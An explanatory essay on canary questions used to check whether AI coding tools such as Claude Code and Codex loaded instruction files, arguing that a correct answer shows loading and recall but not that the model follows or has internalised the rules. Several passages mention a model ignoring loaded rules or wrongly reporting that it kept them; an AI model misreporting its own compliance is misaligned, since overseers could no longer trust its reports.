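# Canary questions and loaded instructions: what correct answers show about whether a language model follows its rules

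## What is a canary question, and what do people use it to check?

A canary question is a question whose answer appears only in the standing instructions that someone has given to a language model. A correct answer is a sign that the instructions reached the model. The name refers to the caged canaries that miners carried underground to warn them of gas. Programmers use canary questions to check whether AI coding tools have loaded the right files of written rules. The tools load these files automatically, and an ordinary reply seldom shows whether they loaded the right ones.

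Some people go further and take a correct answer to mean that the model is following the rules, or even that it has "internalised" them. Judging that inference requires some knowledge of how the rules get to the model.

### How standing instructions reach a model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Training fixes the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it continues a text. After that, a reply depends on the weights and on the context window, which holds the instructions, conversation, files and tool results the model can read as it replies.

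A coding tool wraps software around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding tool Claude Code, calls this software the harness. The harness gives the model access to files and commands, and it fills the context window. Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh window, so a correction that a user typed yesterday has no effect today unless a program adds it to the new window.

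Standing instructions reach the model in two main ways. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the harness sends before the conversation in every request. In Claude Code, it covers tool use, safe behaviour and the format of replies. An instruction file is a text file of standing instructions, usually kept in the project, that the harness inserts into the context window. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, while OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md, which several other tools also accept. Loaded instructions are standing instructions that are in the context window, whichever way they got there.

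Such files are common and often long. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 software projects. The median file for Claude Code was 485 words long, and one project had a file of 329 lines in 74 sections. Of the files whose contents the researchers sorted by type, 75.9% included test procedures, the most common type, and 14.8% included security requirements.

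According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in the folder where the user started it and in every folder above that one. It joins them into a single text, with the file nearest to the user's work last, and passes this text to the model as a message after the system prompt. The rules are then in the same context window as the user's request and the source code. Claude Code adds a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder only when the model reads or edits something in that subfolder.

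Codex works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it takes one file from the user's personal settings folder. It then checks each folder from the top of the project down to the current one, takes at most one file from each, and joins all the files with blank lines.

Each of these procedures can leave a file out under conditions that are easy to miss. By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default. The code editor Zed accepts eight file names but uses only the first match on its list, where CLAUDE.md comes last, according to Zed's *Using Rules*. People use a canary question to check whether the rules were loaded, because a team can otherwise write careful rules, see the tool produce reasonable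 code, and never learn that the rules were missing.

### How people make and ask one

The simplest way to check whether an instruction file loaded is to ask the model an open-ended question about its instructions. OpenAI tells users to start Codex with the prompt "Summarize the current instructions" and to expect it to quote items from the file. Anthropic suggests a similar check for certain older versions of Claude Code, whose list of loaded files left out AGENTS.md. In current versions, the `/context` command lists the files that loaded at launch. The harness produces this list, so it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

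Adobe's *Health Check Prompt* is a list of ten questions that a team asks its coding agent (a model that can act on files and run commands) once a month or after any structural change to the project. Question 2 is a more pointed canary question. It tells the agent, "Without re-reading any files, list the top 3 hard constraints" that it currently has in context. Adobe's scheme keeps the most important rules in a file called INVARIANTS.md. If the agent can't list the constraints, or its list is much shorter than the file, Adobe concludes that the software around the model isn't delivering the file intact.

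The ban on re-reading makes this a test of loading. Without it, an agent with access to the project could open INVARIANTS.md, copy three lines and pass, even if the tool had loaded nothing. Adobe also tells teams to ask the question in the same software their agents use in production. Some systems, including agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, can re-route or override the system prompt and silently drop the rules, so a check in Claude Code may pass while the production agent works without them.

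The prompt has weaknesses as a test, though. Question 1 requires the agent to check every file path mentioned in INVARIANTS.md, so an agent that takes the questions in order will probably have opened the file before it reaches question 2. The agent must also output a table of results and "nothing else", and in Adobe's sample the row for question 2 contains only a pass mark and a dash. A team that follows the sample sees the agent's judgment of its own recall but not the three constraints. Asking question 2 alone in a new session and comparing the answer with the file would be a better test.

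Adobe asks about real rules, some of which a model might guess because many projects forbid the same things. To rule out guessing, a team can plant a detection string, a run of characters that occurs nowhere else in the project. Suppose the team wants to know whether Claude Code loads the files in its rules folder at the start of a session or whether the model has to open them. The team adds a file containing the string to that folder. Someone then starts a new session, asks for the string without quoting any part of it, and checks that the model opens no file before it answers. If the model answers with the string, the tool loaded the file.

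A canary question can produce a miss even when loading works as designed. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments, a kind of hidden note, out of a CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model, so loading the file would never give the model a string hidden in one. A rule tied to particular files loads only once the model works with a matching file, so asking for its string in the first message would also produce a miss.

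People can also use a canary question to check whether a tool has loaded a file it should have left out. In January 2026, sthaber1, a user of the code editor Cursor, reported in *Cursor loads CLAUDE.md even when the "third party rules" toggle is turned off* that the editor kept loading the file after the user had turned the setting off. When asked which prompts it knew of without reading any additional files, the agent recited CLAUDE.md. Someone who replied could reproduce this only on the first run after changing the setting, whereas sthaber1 saw it in new agents with the setting off throughout. Both reasonably treated the recital as proof that the text was in the context window.

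A question makes a poor canary when the model can find the answer outside the instruction file. A Panaversity course page has students start a new session and ask, "What's the tech stack for this project?" (which languages and software components it uses). If Claude names them without a reminder, the students are meant to conclude that CLAUDE.md loaded. But Claude wrote that file earlier in the same exercise by looking through the project, so a model that never received the file could find the same facts in the project.

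A related device, the marker canary, is a trivial rule added to the instructions that should visibly affect every reply, such as addressing the user by an odd name. Users watch for the first reply without the name.

### An example, and the claims people draw from it

An invented instruction file will serve as the running example. A small software team keeps it at the top of its project, and it reads in full:

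```
The code word is quellabrast.

- Run the tests before every commit.
- Never edit files in the migrations folder.
- Stage files by name. Do not stage everything at once.
```

A commit is a saved snapshot of the project. Staging means choosing which changed files go into the next commit, and one command can stage them all, including files that nobody meant to save. The migrations folder holds scripts that change a database's structure, and editing a script that has already run can leave two copies of the database with different structures.

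A member of the team opens a new session and asks, "What is the code word?" The model opens no files and answers correctly. People draw some or all of the following conclusions from an answer like this, here in order from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The tool loaded the file.
2. The model can read the file, in the sense that it can find a line in it and reproduce that line when asked.
3. The model acts on the rule that the user asked about.
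4. The model acts on the other rules in the file as well.
5. The model acts on the rules because of the file.
6. The model has internalised the rules.

Users rarely separate these claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. *Agent Context Loader*, a set of instructions that a user can add to Claude Code, tests whether instructions were loaded by checking for a canary response and warning the user if it is missing. Its stated purpose is that the agent should always operate "with full awareness" of the user's and the project's instructions, which is much more than the check can detect. *The Dog Ate My Homework* (2026), a developer's blog post, makes a similar leap from a block the agent prints to list the context files it has read. The post calls this block a "compliance canary" and says that a user who looks for it needn't verify that the agent read all seven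 files. Adobe is more careful, labeling its question "constraint propagation" and drawing a conclusion only about whether the instructions were delivered.

Each step up the list needs its own evidence. A correct code word is good evidence that the text was loaded and that the model read it, though in some cases a correct answer can mislead about loading. The code word shows recall, which means correctly stating what the loaded text contains when asked.

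Adherence means acting on a rule. The code word can't test adherence because it isn't a rule, so the model can't break it. The team could ask a better question, such as what the model must do before a commit, and the model might well answer correctly that it must run the tests. The team would still have to check whether the tests run before the next commit.

The makers of these tools don't promise that the model will follow its instructions. Anthropic writes that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files and its own saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow the file, but "there's no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflict. For anything that must happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. The team could use a hook to block every edit to the migrations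 folder, even by a model that had never seen the instruction file.

Following one rule is also weak evidence that a model follows the others. The testing rule requires an extra step, the migrations rule forbids an action, and the staging rule prohibits the most convenient command. In a session that never touches the database, the model has little reason to break the migrations rule, so an untouched folder is almost no evidence that the model follows it. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence, so a team with a long file can't assume that a model that follows the one rule they checked also follows the rest.

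Even if the team watches the model follow all three rules for a week, the file may not be the cause. The model may run tests before committing because it learned to in training, or because the user mentioned tests in the request. To check whether the file made the difference, the team would have to run the same tasks without the rule and see whether the behaviour changes. The staging rule may be the most informative of the three, if the model stages everything at once by default.

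The claim that the model has internalised the rules is the hardest to define, since "internalised" can mean that the rules guide its conduct across cases without anyone reminding or watching it, or that training has stored their effect in its weights. The canary question can't test whether the rules are stored in the weights, because the team invented "quellabrast" so that the model could have got it only from the context window.

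## What does a correct answer establish?

A correct answer to a well-made canary question is strong evidence that the instructions reached the model. This is worth checking first because a model can't follow a rule it never received. According to Anthropic's *Debug your config*, a troubleshooting guide for Claude Code, when Claude ignores an instruction, the file usually didn't load, it loaded from an unexpected place, or another file overrode it. Anthropic gives no figures to support "usually", but these failures are easy to produce and hard to notice.

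### How rules go missing without an error

*whyrule* is a free program that searches a project for faulty instructions, according to its page on PyPI, a public index of Python software. About a dozen of the faults it lists keep a rule from reaching Claude Code's model without producing an error message.

Suppose the team from the running example moves its migrations rule into a separate file and adds the line `@docs/database.md` to CLAUDE.md. Claude Code treats this line as an import and inserts the named file at launch. If someone later renames the docs folder, the import inserts nothing, but CLAUDE.md still looks right to anyone who opens it. The file also looks right if someone has put a rule inside a hidden comment, which Claude Code strips out.

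A team can use a path filter to limit a rule to certain files, but the filter may match fewer files than the team expects. For example, `src/*.ts` matches TypeScript files directly inside the src folder but skips those in subfolders, because a single asterisk doesn't match across folders. If all the code is in subfolders, the filter matches nothing and the rule never loads.

Some failures affect only one member of a team. Users can keep private notes in a file called CLAUDE.local.md, but by default Claude Code doesn't read the project's AGENTS.md if that file exists. A programmer who creates the file to add a personal preference can therefore stop Claude Code from reading the team's rules in their own sessions, while it still reads them for everyone else.

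Rules can also fail to reach the model because a file is too long. Claude Code skips a CLAUDE.md larger than 4 MiB entirely. It has a lower limit for files that load during the work, such as those in subfolders, and passes on only the beginning of a longer file, with an instruction to read the rest. Codex has the 32 KiB limit on combined size, and *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that it cut off the excess with no warning on screen or in the log. Codex adds files from the top of the project downwards, so the text it drops comes from the folders nearest to the work. Vaughan adds that users who run into this tend to blame the model or the prompt.

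A canary question can catch all of these failures if the code word is in the part that went missing.

### What makes the check valid

A correct answer is evidence that the file was loaded only if the model would probably have answered incorrectly without it. The answer must therefore be hard to guess, such as an invented word, and must not appear in the question, as it does in "Is the code word quellabrast?"

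The model can also copy the code word from its own earlier reply in the conversation. This matters most after compaction, when the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. Claude Code then reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, but it doesn't reload a subfolder's file until the model works in that subfolder again. The summary might therefore preserve the subfolder's code word when its rules are no longer in the context.

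Starting a new session removes most of this risk, but Claude Code carries the model's own notes from one session to the next. Anthropic says that Claude leaves out of these notes anything CLAUDE.md already contains, but a careful user can open them and look for the word.

Training data is a less likely source, but the model could have learned the code word there if the team copied it from a popular tutorial. The team can easily avoid this by inventing a new word. Changing the word with each important edit also helps to identify which version of the file loaded. Claude Code doesn't re-read CLAUDE.md on every turn, so an edit made during a session may not take effect until the next one, as Anthropic explains on a support page. If the model gives the old word after an edit, it is working from an old copy.

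For a correct answer to show that the file was loaded, the model also must not have opened the file to find it. A model that opened the file could even report a string in a hidden comment, which loading leaves out. Adobe's question tells the model not to re-read the file, but the model might ignore that instruction, so the user should check the session for file reads.

The code word in the running example is on the first line, so a tool that loaded only that line would still produce a correct answer. The last line is a better place because the tools that shorten files keep the beginning. Each imported file needs its own code word. Even then, a correct answer doesn't rule out a missing rule in the middle, such as one inside a comment.

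The team can test the question by asking it in a session where the model shouldn't be able to answer correctly. Claude Code has a safe mode that starts a session without CLAUDE.md. If the model still gives the code word, it guessed the word, learned it in training or opened the file. Safe mode also turns off the model's saved notes, so this test can't show whether the model gets the word from them in normal sessions.

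### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the file failed to load, because a model can fail the question with the whole file in its context window. It may decline to disclose its instructions, particularly if the company running the service has told it to keep them confidential. "What is the code word?" also sounds like a request for a password, so a neutral question, such as "Which unusual word appears in your project instructions?", may avoid a refusal.

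The model may also overlook the line in a very long context, or the harness may have loaded the rules but cut off the line with the code word. It is a worse problem if the harness keeps the code word but cuts off the rules, because the model then answers correctly without having the rules.

So when an answer is wrong, the team should look for the cause. Repeating the question in a new session helps if the cause was an oversight or a stale copy, but a refusal will probably recur. To find out which files loaded, the team needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

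### Loading logs and inspection commands

Claude Code offers several such records, which are easy to confuse. The `/context` command lists the files that loaded at launch, while `/memory` lists the places where instruction files belong so that the user can open and edit them. The `/memory` list includes entries for CLAUDE.md files that don't exist yet, so finding CLAUDE.md there doesn't show that the file loaded. However, Anthropic does recommend `/memory` for checking whether Claude has read an AGENTS.md.

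A file in a subfolder doesn't appear in the launch list because it loads later. Claude Code prints a line in the terminal when it does. For a full record, a user can set up the InstructionsLoaded hook, which logs which files load, when and why. Codex users can turn on a plain-text log, which OpenAI recommends for auditing which files Codex loaded.

A reliable log, where one exists, is usually a better check than a question because it lists every loaded file and doesn't depend on the model's answer, which could be a guess or a refusal. But a list of files doesn't show whether a particular sentence reached the model. Claude Code can list a CLAUDE.md file even when it has removed a rule from the text it loads, and a canary question about that rule would reveal the omission.

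Some displays are also wrong. In *AGENTS.md not always loaded*, a Cursor user reported that on Windows the settings page listed AGENTS.md even when the file was missing from the context window. The user checked by asking the agent to name its workspace rules without reading any file, and called this "the only reliable way to verify". That may be too strong, since a model could guess that a project has a file called AGENTS.md. Asking for an invented word from the file would have been safer. Still, the question tested what text the model had received, while the settings page showed what the editor was configured to send.

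Once a log or a good canary question has ruled out a loading failure, the user can look for other causes of a broken rule. Plannotator (2026), a software project that publishes guidance on coding agents, lists conflicting instructions, vague wording and an agent losing track of a rule during a long run of tool calls. A correct code word doesn't rule out any of these.

### How much a correct answer says about adherence

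A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a correct answer should raise the team's confidence in the model's behaviour. Let L mean that the file loaded, and let F mean that the model runs the tests before its next commit, as the file requires. F can be true even if the file never loaded, because the model might run the tests for another reason.

The file loads in 90% of sessions. When it loads, the model runs the tests 60% of the time; when it doesn't, the model still runs them 10% of the time out of habit. The model gives the code word in 99% of sessions with the file and 1% of sessions without it. Assume for now that, once it is settled whether the file loaded, knowing the answer to the canary question tells the team nothing more about F. Then:

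```
Before the question:
P(F)        = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1             = 0.55

After a correct answer:
P(pass)     = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01           = 0.892
P(L | pass) = 0.891 / 0.892                     ≈ 0.999
P(F | pass) ≈ 0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.1         ≈ 0.60

After a wrong answer:
P(L | fail) = 0.009 / 0.108                     ≈ 0.083
P(F | fail) ≈ 0.083 × 0.6 + 0.917 × 0.1         ≈ 0.14
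```

A correct answer to the canary question makes the team almost certain that the file loaded, but it raises the chance that the model will run the tests only from 55% to about 60%. A wrong answer is more informative because it lowers that chance from 55% to about 14%.

P(F | pass) can't exceed 60%, because it is a weighted average of the chance of adherence with the file (0.6) and without it (0.1). Even a hundred canary questions couldn't raise it above 60%, because they could only bring the team closer to certainty that the file loaded. A correct answer can add at most the chance that the file was missing multiplied by the difference that loading makes to the chance of adherence, which here is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points.

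Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change to the example | P(F) before | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 59.9% | 14.2% |
| The file loads in only half of sessions | 35% | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Without the file, the model guesses correctly half the time | 55% | 57.3% | 17.6% |
| With the file, the model gives the word only 80% of the time | 55% | 59.9% | 42.3% |

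The question is most informative when loading is unreliable, as in a new set-up, where a correct answer adds almost 25 points, though the ceiling does not change. The last row quantifies the ambiguity of a wrong answer, which is only a mild warning if the model often refuses or overlooks the word.

The team can raise the ceiling only by raising P(F | L), the probability that the model acts on a rule it has received. The canary question can't measure this probability.

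### When recall and adherence share a cause

The calculation assumed that recall and adherence are independent once the file has loaded, which is wrong if something impairs both. A very long context is the obvious candidate, since a model that overlooks the code word among thousands of lines may overlook the testing rule too. Anthropic warns that long files reduce adherence, but it gives no figures and doesn't cover recall.

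If both fall together, a correct answer gives some extra information. Suppose that 80% of the sessions in which the file loads are short. The model gives the code word in 99% of these short sessions and runs the tests in 70% of them. In the long sessions, it gives the word half the time and runs the tests 20% of the time. Overall adherence when the file loads is still 60%, but a correct answer raises the chance of adherence from 55% to about 64%, above the earlier ceiling of 60%, because it suggests that the session is short.

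The gain is modest, and the team could get most of it by checking the session's length. Among short sessions alone, the independence assumption holds again in this example and the ceiling is 70%. The effect is weaker still because people tend to ask the question at the start of a session, when the context is short and recall is easy, whereas the commit may come hours later. Asking just before the commit would reveal more about the state of the context, but the question might then act as a reminder.

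A correct answer can even be a sign that the model is breaking a rule. If the file includes a rule against revealing its contents, a model that follows the rule will refuse to give the code word, so a correct answer means the model ignored it.

### Has the question tested the claim?

The calculation needed a starting probability for everything, and a team rarely has one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, instead proposes a severity requirement: the data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have passed a test that it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Severity measures how thoroughly the data test a claim, not how probable the claim is.

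The same test can be severe for one claim and useless for another. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a blog post, Mayo warns against calling a test severe without saying which claim it tests. If the file had not loaded, the model in the invented example would fail the canary question 99% of the time, so a correct answer means that the claim that the file loaded has passed a severe test.

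The claim that the model will run the tests could be false because the file never loaded, which the question would probably detect. It could also be false because the model has the file but ignores the rule. Under the independence assumption, such a model gives the code word 99% of the time, as often as a model that obeys. In the first example, the model still answers correctly in 79% of all the sessions where it skips the tests, for either reason, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that it will run them.

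People can wrongly infer adherence from a correct answer when they compare too few possibilities. A correct answer is 99 times as likely from a model that has the file and follows it as from a model that never received it. This comparison doesn't establish adherence, because it omits a model that has the file and ignores it, which can also answer correctly. Mayo criticises a similar argument about swans. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is hardly good evidence that 90% of swans are white, because many other proportions remain possible.

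Statisticians disagree about severity. Mayo argues against statisticians who judge evidence by how probable the data are under each of two competing hypotheses, ignoring other results the test could have produced. The dispute makes little difference here, provided that the two hypotheses are that the model follows the rule and that it doesn't. In the first example, the model gives the code word in 97% of sessions when it runs the tests and in 79% when it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.2, so on either view a correct code word is weak evidence that the model ran the tests.

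Severity does give teams a reason for caution when their models usually obey. If a model acts on 98% of the rules it receives, a correct code word leaves the team about 98% confident that it will run the tests. That confidence may be justified, but it comes from whatever evidence established the 98% rate. The canary question showed only that the file had loaded.

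## What would it mean to follow or internalise a rule?

Before a team can measure how often a model follows a loaded rule, it has to decide what counts as following one. People use the phrase for at least four different things. For the rule "Run the tests before every commit" in the running example, they are:

1. The model can state the rule when someone asks.
2. Its behaviour fits the rule: the tests do run before each commit, for whatever reason.
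3. The rule guides the behaviour: the tests run because the file requires it.
4. The model is disposed to keep the rule, so it would also run the tests in cases that nobody has observed yet.

Philosophers worked out most of these distinctions for people, but we can also apply them to a program without assuming it has a mind.

### Reciting a rule and applying it

In *The Concept of Mind*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) separated knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. His main example is a boy learning chess. If the boy can recite the rules from memory but do nothing else, he doesn't know how to play. To know how, he must make permitted moves and avoid forbidden ones. Another boy might learn how to play by watching others, without being able to state a single rule.

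A model that answers "I must run the tests first" has recited a rule, as Ryle's reciting boy did, but this doesn't show that it follows the rule. A model may also follow a rule it can't state, as Ryle's second boy did, so being unable to state a rule doesn't show that a model breaks it.

Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. He objected that a person can consider a rule well or badly. If considering it well required considering a further rule, the process would never end. He also pointed out that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general merely by endorsing Clausewitz's principles of strategy. A rule is general and can't describe every detail of a situation, so a person who accepts it must still see when it applies and what it requires there.

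The team would run into this regress if it tried to make the model follow the testing rule by adding the line "Reread these rules before every commit". The model would have to act on that line at the right moment, and a further line telling it to do so would have the same problem. The extra line might help in practice, but at some point the model has to act on an instruction without consulting another one.

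Some later philosophers hold that grasping a truth is an inner state that can make an action intelligent, even if the person never stops to consult that truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies that this view assumes the kind of mental state whose role Ryle disputed. The team can leave the dispute open, because both sides can accept Ryle's observation that people break their own rules.

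### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Suppose the tests run before every commit for a week. The file may have had nothing to do with it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if it causes the behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it.

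Quine imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. Exactly the same sentences are correct under both sets of rules, so the boys from both schools end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them.

A model that runs tests out of habit is like the native speakers. Its behaviour fits the rule in the file, but the rule doesn't guide it, so the model would still run tests if the rule were removed.

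Quine's definition gives recall a larger role than Ryle's. If guidance requires the ability to state the rule, a correct answer to a question about the testing rule shows that the model meets one of the conditions for guidance. It doesn't show that the rule causes the model to run the tests, since a model can state the rule perfectly and still run them only out of habit.

The definition was controversial. Quine was arguing against Noam Chomsky and other linguists, who held that speakers are guided by rules they can't state. He didn't rule this out, but insisted that such guidance must make some difference to what speakers would do in observable circumstances. King reports in *Quine and Chomsky* a consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, but disagrees with it. A language model may well be the kind of case Chomsky had in mind, because text in the context window can affect what it writes whether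 or not it can report that text. Quine's demand for an observable difference would still apply.

### What a rule requires in a new case

The migrations rule in the example is "Never edit files in the migrations folder". Suppose the model needs to add a column to the database. It might create a new script in the folder, rename an old one, or run a command that rewrites an old script. Someone determined to defend the model could interpret "edit" so that each of these actions complies with the rule.

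Section 201 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, sets out the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because every action can be made to agree with the rule on some interpretation. Every action can then also be made to conflict with the rule, so agreement and conflict lose their meaning. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. He wanted to keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

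When a model answers a question about the migrations rule, it produces another expression of the rule. If it answers, "I must not modify anything in migrations", the team still doesn't know whether it would treat adding a new script as a modification. The team could ask, but the answer would be another sentence that has to be applied. For the programmers, established practice settles the matter. They might, for example, add new scripts freely and leave the old ones alone. Wittgenstein similarly argued that a signpost can direct people only where there is a custom of using signposts.

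Section 202 adds that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". If it were, nobody could be wrong about whether they were obeying one. A model can likewise be wrong when it reports that it kept all three rules, so the team needs to check the report against the session's record.

### Being disposed to keep a rule

People who say that a model follows a rule are usually predicting what it would do. On Ryle's account of dispositions, to call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, which can be true of a glass that is never struck. Likewise, a model disposed to keep the migrations rule would leave the old scripts alone even if editing one were the quickest way to fix a fault, whether or not that situation ever comes up.

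Ryle thought that most of the interesting human dispositions, unlike brittleness, show themselves in indefinitely many ways. To portray her heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show what the heroine did, said and felt in all sorts of situations. The testing rule calls for less variety, but still for more than one kind of action. A model that follows it should run the tests before a small commit at the end of a long session, and should hold the commit back if the test program won't start.

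Ryle also distinguished habits from intelligent capacities. Each performance of a habit copies the last, whereas someone with an intelligent capacity keeps adjusting, like a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark. Suppose the team moves its tests to another folder, and the old command now finds no tests and finishes without an error. A model that keeps running the old command before every commit out of habit no longer serves the rule's purpose.

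### Two senses of "internalised"

In social psychology, "internalisation" has a technical use that goes back to Herbert Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), which distinguishes three ways people accept influence from others. In compliance, they do what someone wants in order to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, and tend to do it only while that person can observe them. In identification, they adopt the behaviour as part of a relationship they value, and keep it up while the relationship is on their minds. In internalisation, they accept the behaviour because it agrees with their own values, and it appears whenever the issue comes up, observed or not. Kelman wanted to explain when changes in behaviour are temporary and superficial and when they last.

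Kelman (2006) recalls in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that he first tested his model of social influence on persuasive messages addressed to people. His model does not show that a language model has values for a rule to agree with. But the behavioural sense of "internalised" doesn't require such values, only that a rule guides conduct without reminders or observation. The testing rule would be internalised in this sense if the language model ran the tests because of the rule, even when the user hadn't mentioned testing and nothing suggested that anyone would check.

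It makes sense to count as reminders only prompts beyond the instruction file, such as a user's "don't forget the tests". The file stays in the context window the whole time, so if it counted too, no model working from loaded instructions could internalise a rule in this sense, however reliably it acted.

In the training sense, a model has internalised a rule only if the rule's effect is in its weights, so that the effect persists when the rule's text is no longer in the context window. Loading an instruction file does not change the weights.

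### How training can replace a prompt

Context distillation is designed to produce internalisation in the training sense. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced it for a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful and polite assistant. The prompt improved the model's replies, but it took up space in the context window and used computation every time.

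Simply training the model on the text of the prompt wouldn't have had the same effect. That would make the model more likely to write text resembling the prompt, whereas the researchers wanted it to write what it would have written after reading the prompt. They therefore trained the model to minimise this quantity:

```
L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )
```

Here C is the prompt and X is the text that follows it. The original model's predictions with the prompt are p₀(X | C), and those of the model being trained, which doesn't see the prompt, are p_θ(X). D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of predictions is from the first, and is zero when they match.

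Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the procedure step by step:

1. They put the prompt in front of many passages of text, half from the model's original training data and half from a StackExchange dataset.
2. They ran a model with 52 billion weights over each passage. At every position after the prompt, they stored the 50 likeliest next tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and their probabilities.
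3. They ran the passages without the prompt through the model they were training, and adjusted its weights to bring its predictions closer to the stored ones.

To illustrate the third step, suppose that, just before a commit, a model with the instruction file has a 60% chance of running the tests and a 40% chance of committing straight away. For a second model without the file, the chances are 10% and 90%. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. Training reduces the divergence by shifting the second model's chances towards 60% and 40%, at which point the divergence is zero.

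*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell and colleagues, 2022) used the method for detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The model first answered a task with a full prompt, writing out its working. The researchers kept only the final answer and trained the same model to produce it directly from a much shorter prompt. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) extended the approach from instructions to new facts, which the model learned from raw documents.

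*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) describes a related technique that trains a model to compress a prompt into a few special tokens, which then replace it. The instructions take up less space, but the model has not internalised them in the training sense, because they would have no effect if those tokens were removed from the context.

A model that can give the code word "quellabrast" only while the file is loaded hasn't internalised the word in the training sense. It may still have internalised the file's rules in the behavioural sense, because a model could depend entirely on the file yet follow every rule in it, in every session, without being reminded.

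Internalisation in the training sense also does not guarantee reliable behaviour. In the invented case, the original model ran the tests 60% of the time with the file, so a perfectly distilled model runs them 60% of the time without it. The new model might also be unable to state the rule, if stating it never came up in the training passages. A team that tested such a model with only a canary question could wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

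### Can a few questions show that a model understands a rule?

People may trust a model's correct answer because they would trust the same answer from a colleague. If a new programmer can explain what the testing rule requires, her team will assume she understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked why this inference is sound for people and whether it is sound for models.

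Their answer for people is that human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. To state this formally, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions for which the following holds:

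```
If f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
```

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept. This is guaranteed only for interpretations in F_h, the ways a person might interpret the concept. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

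Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, taking a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. The models had to classify examples as true instances or not, produce new instances under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't qualify.

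In a second experiment, each model produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged its own output in a separate query. A third, automated procedure started from questions in MMLU, a standard exam-style test. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers.

Some of the published rates are easy to misread, because the researchers doubled the error rate wherever random guessing would be right half the time. A rate of 1 then means "no better than chance":

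| Test | Published rate | Approximate share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 28% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Even after halving, these rates are high for models that had just given a correct definition or answer. They varied a good deal between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

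The study's argument depends on its comparison with people, which is its weakest part. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test a human control group. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often pass exams by memorising definitions and typical problems. If so, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either. The researchers also tried adding classification questions to the keystone, and found that models which passed this longer test were only modestly better at further questions.

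The definition of potemkin understanding is also strict, since a single wrong answer anywhere makes f differ from f*. A model that classifies 72% of examples correctly has learned something about the concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that cognitive abilities come in degrees, so a gap between human and model performance doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. It also warns against counting a model's failures while dismissing its successes.

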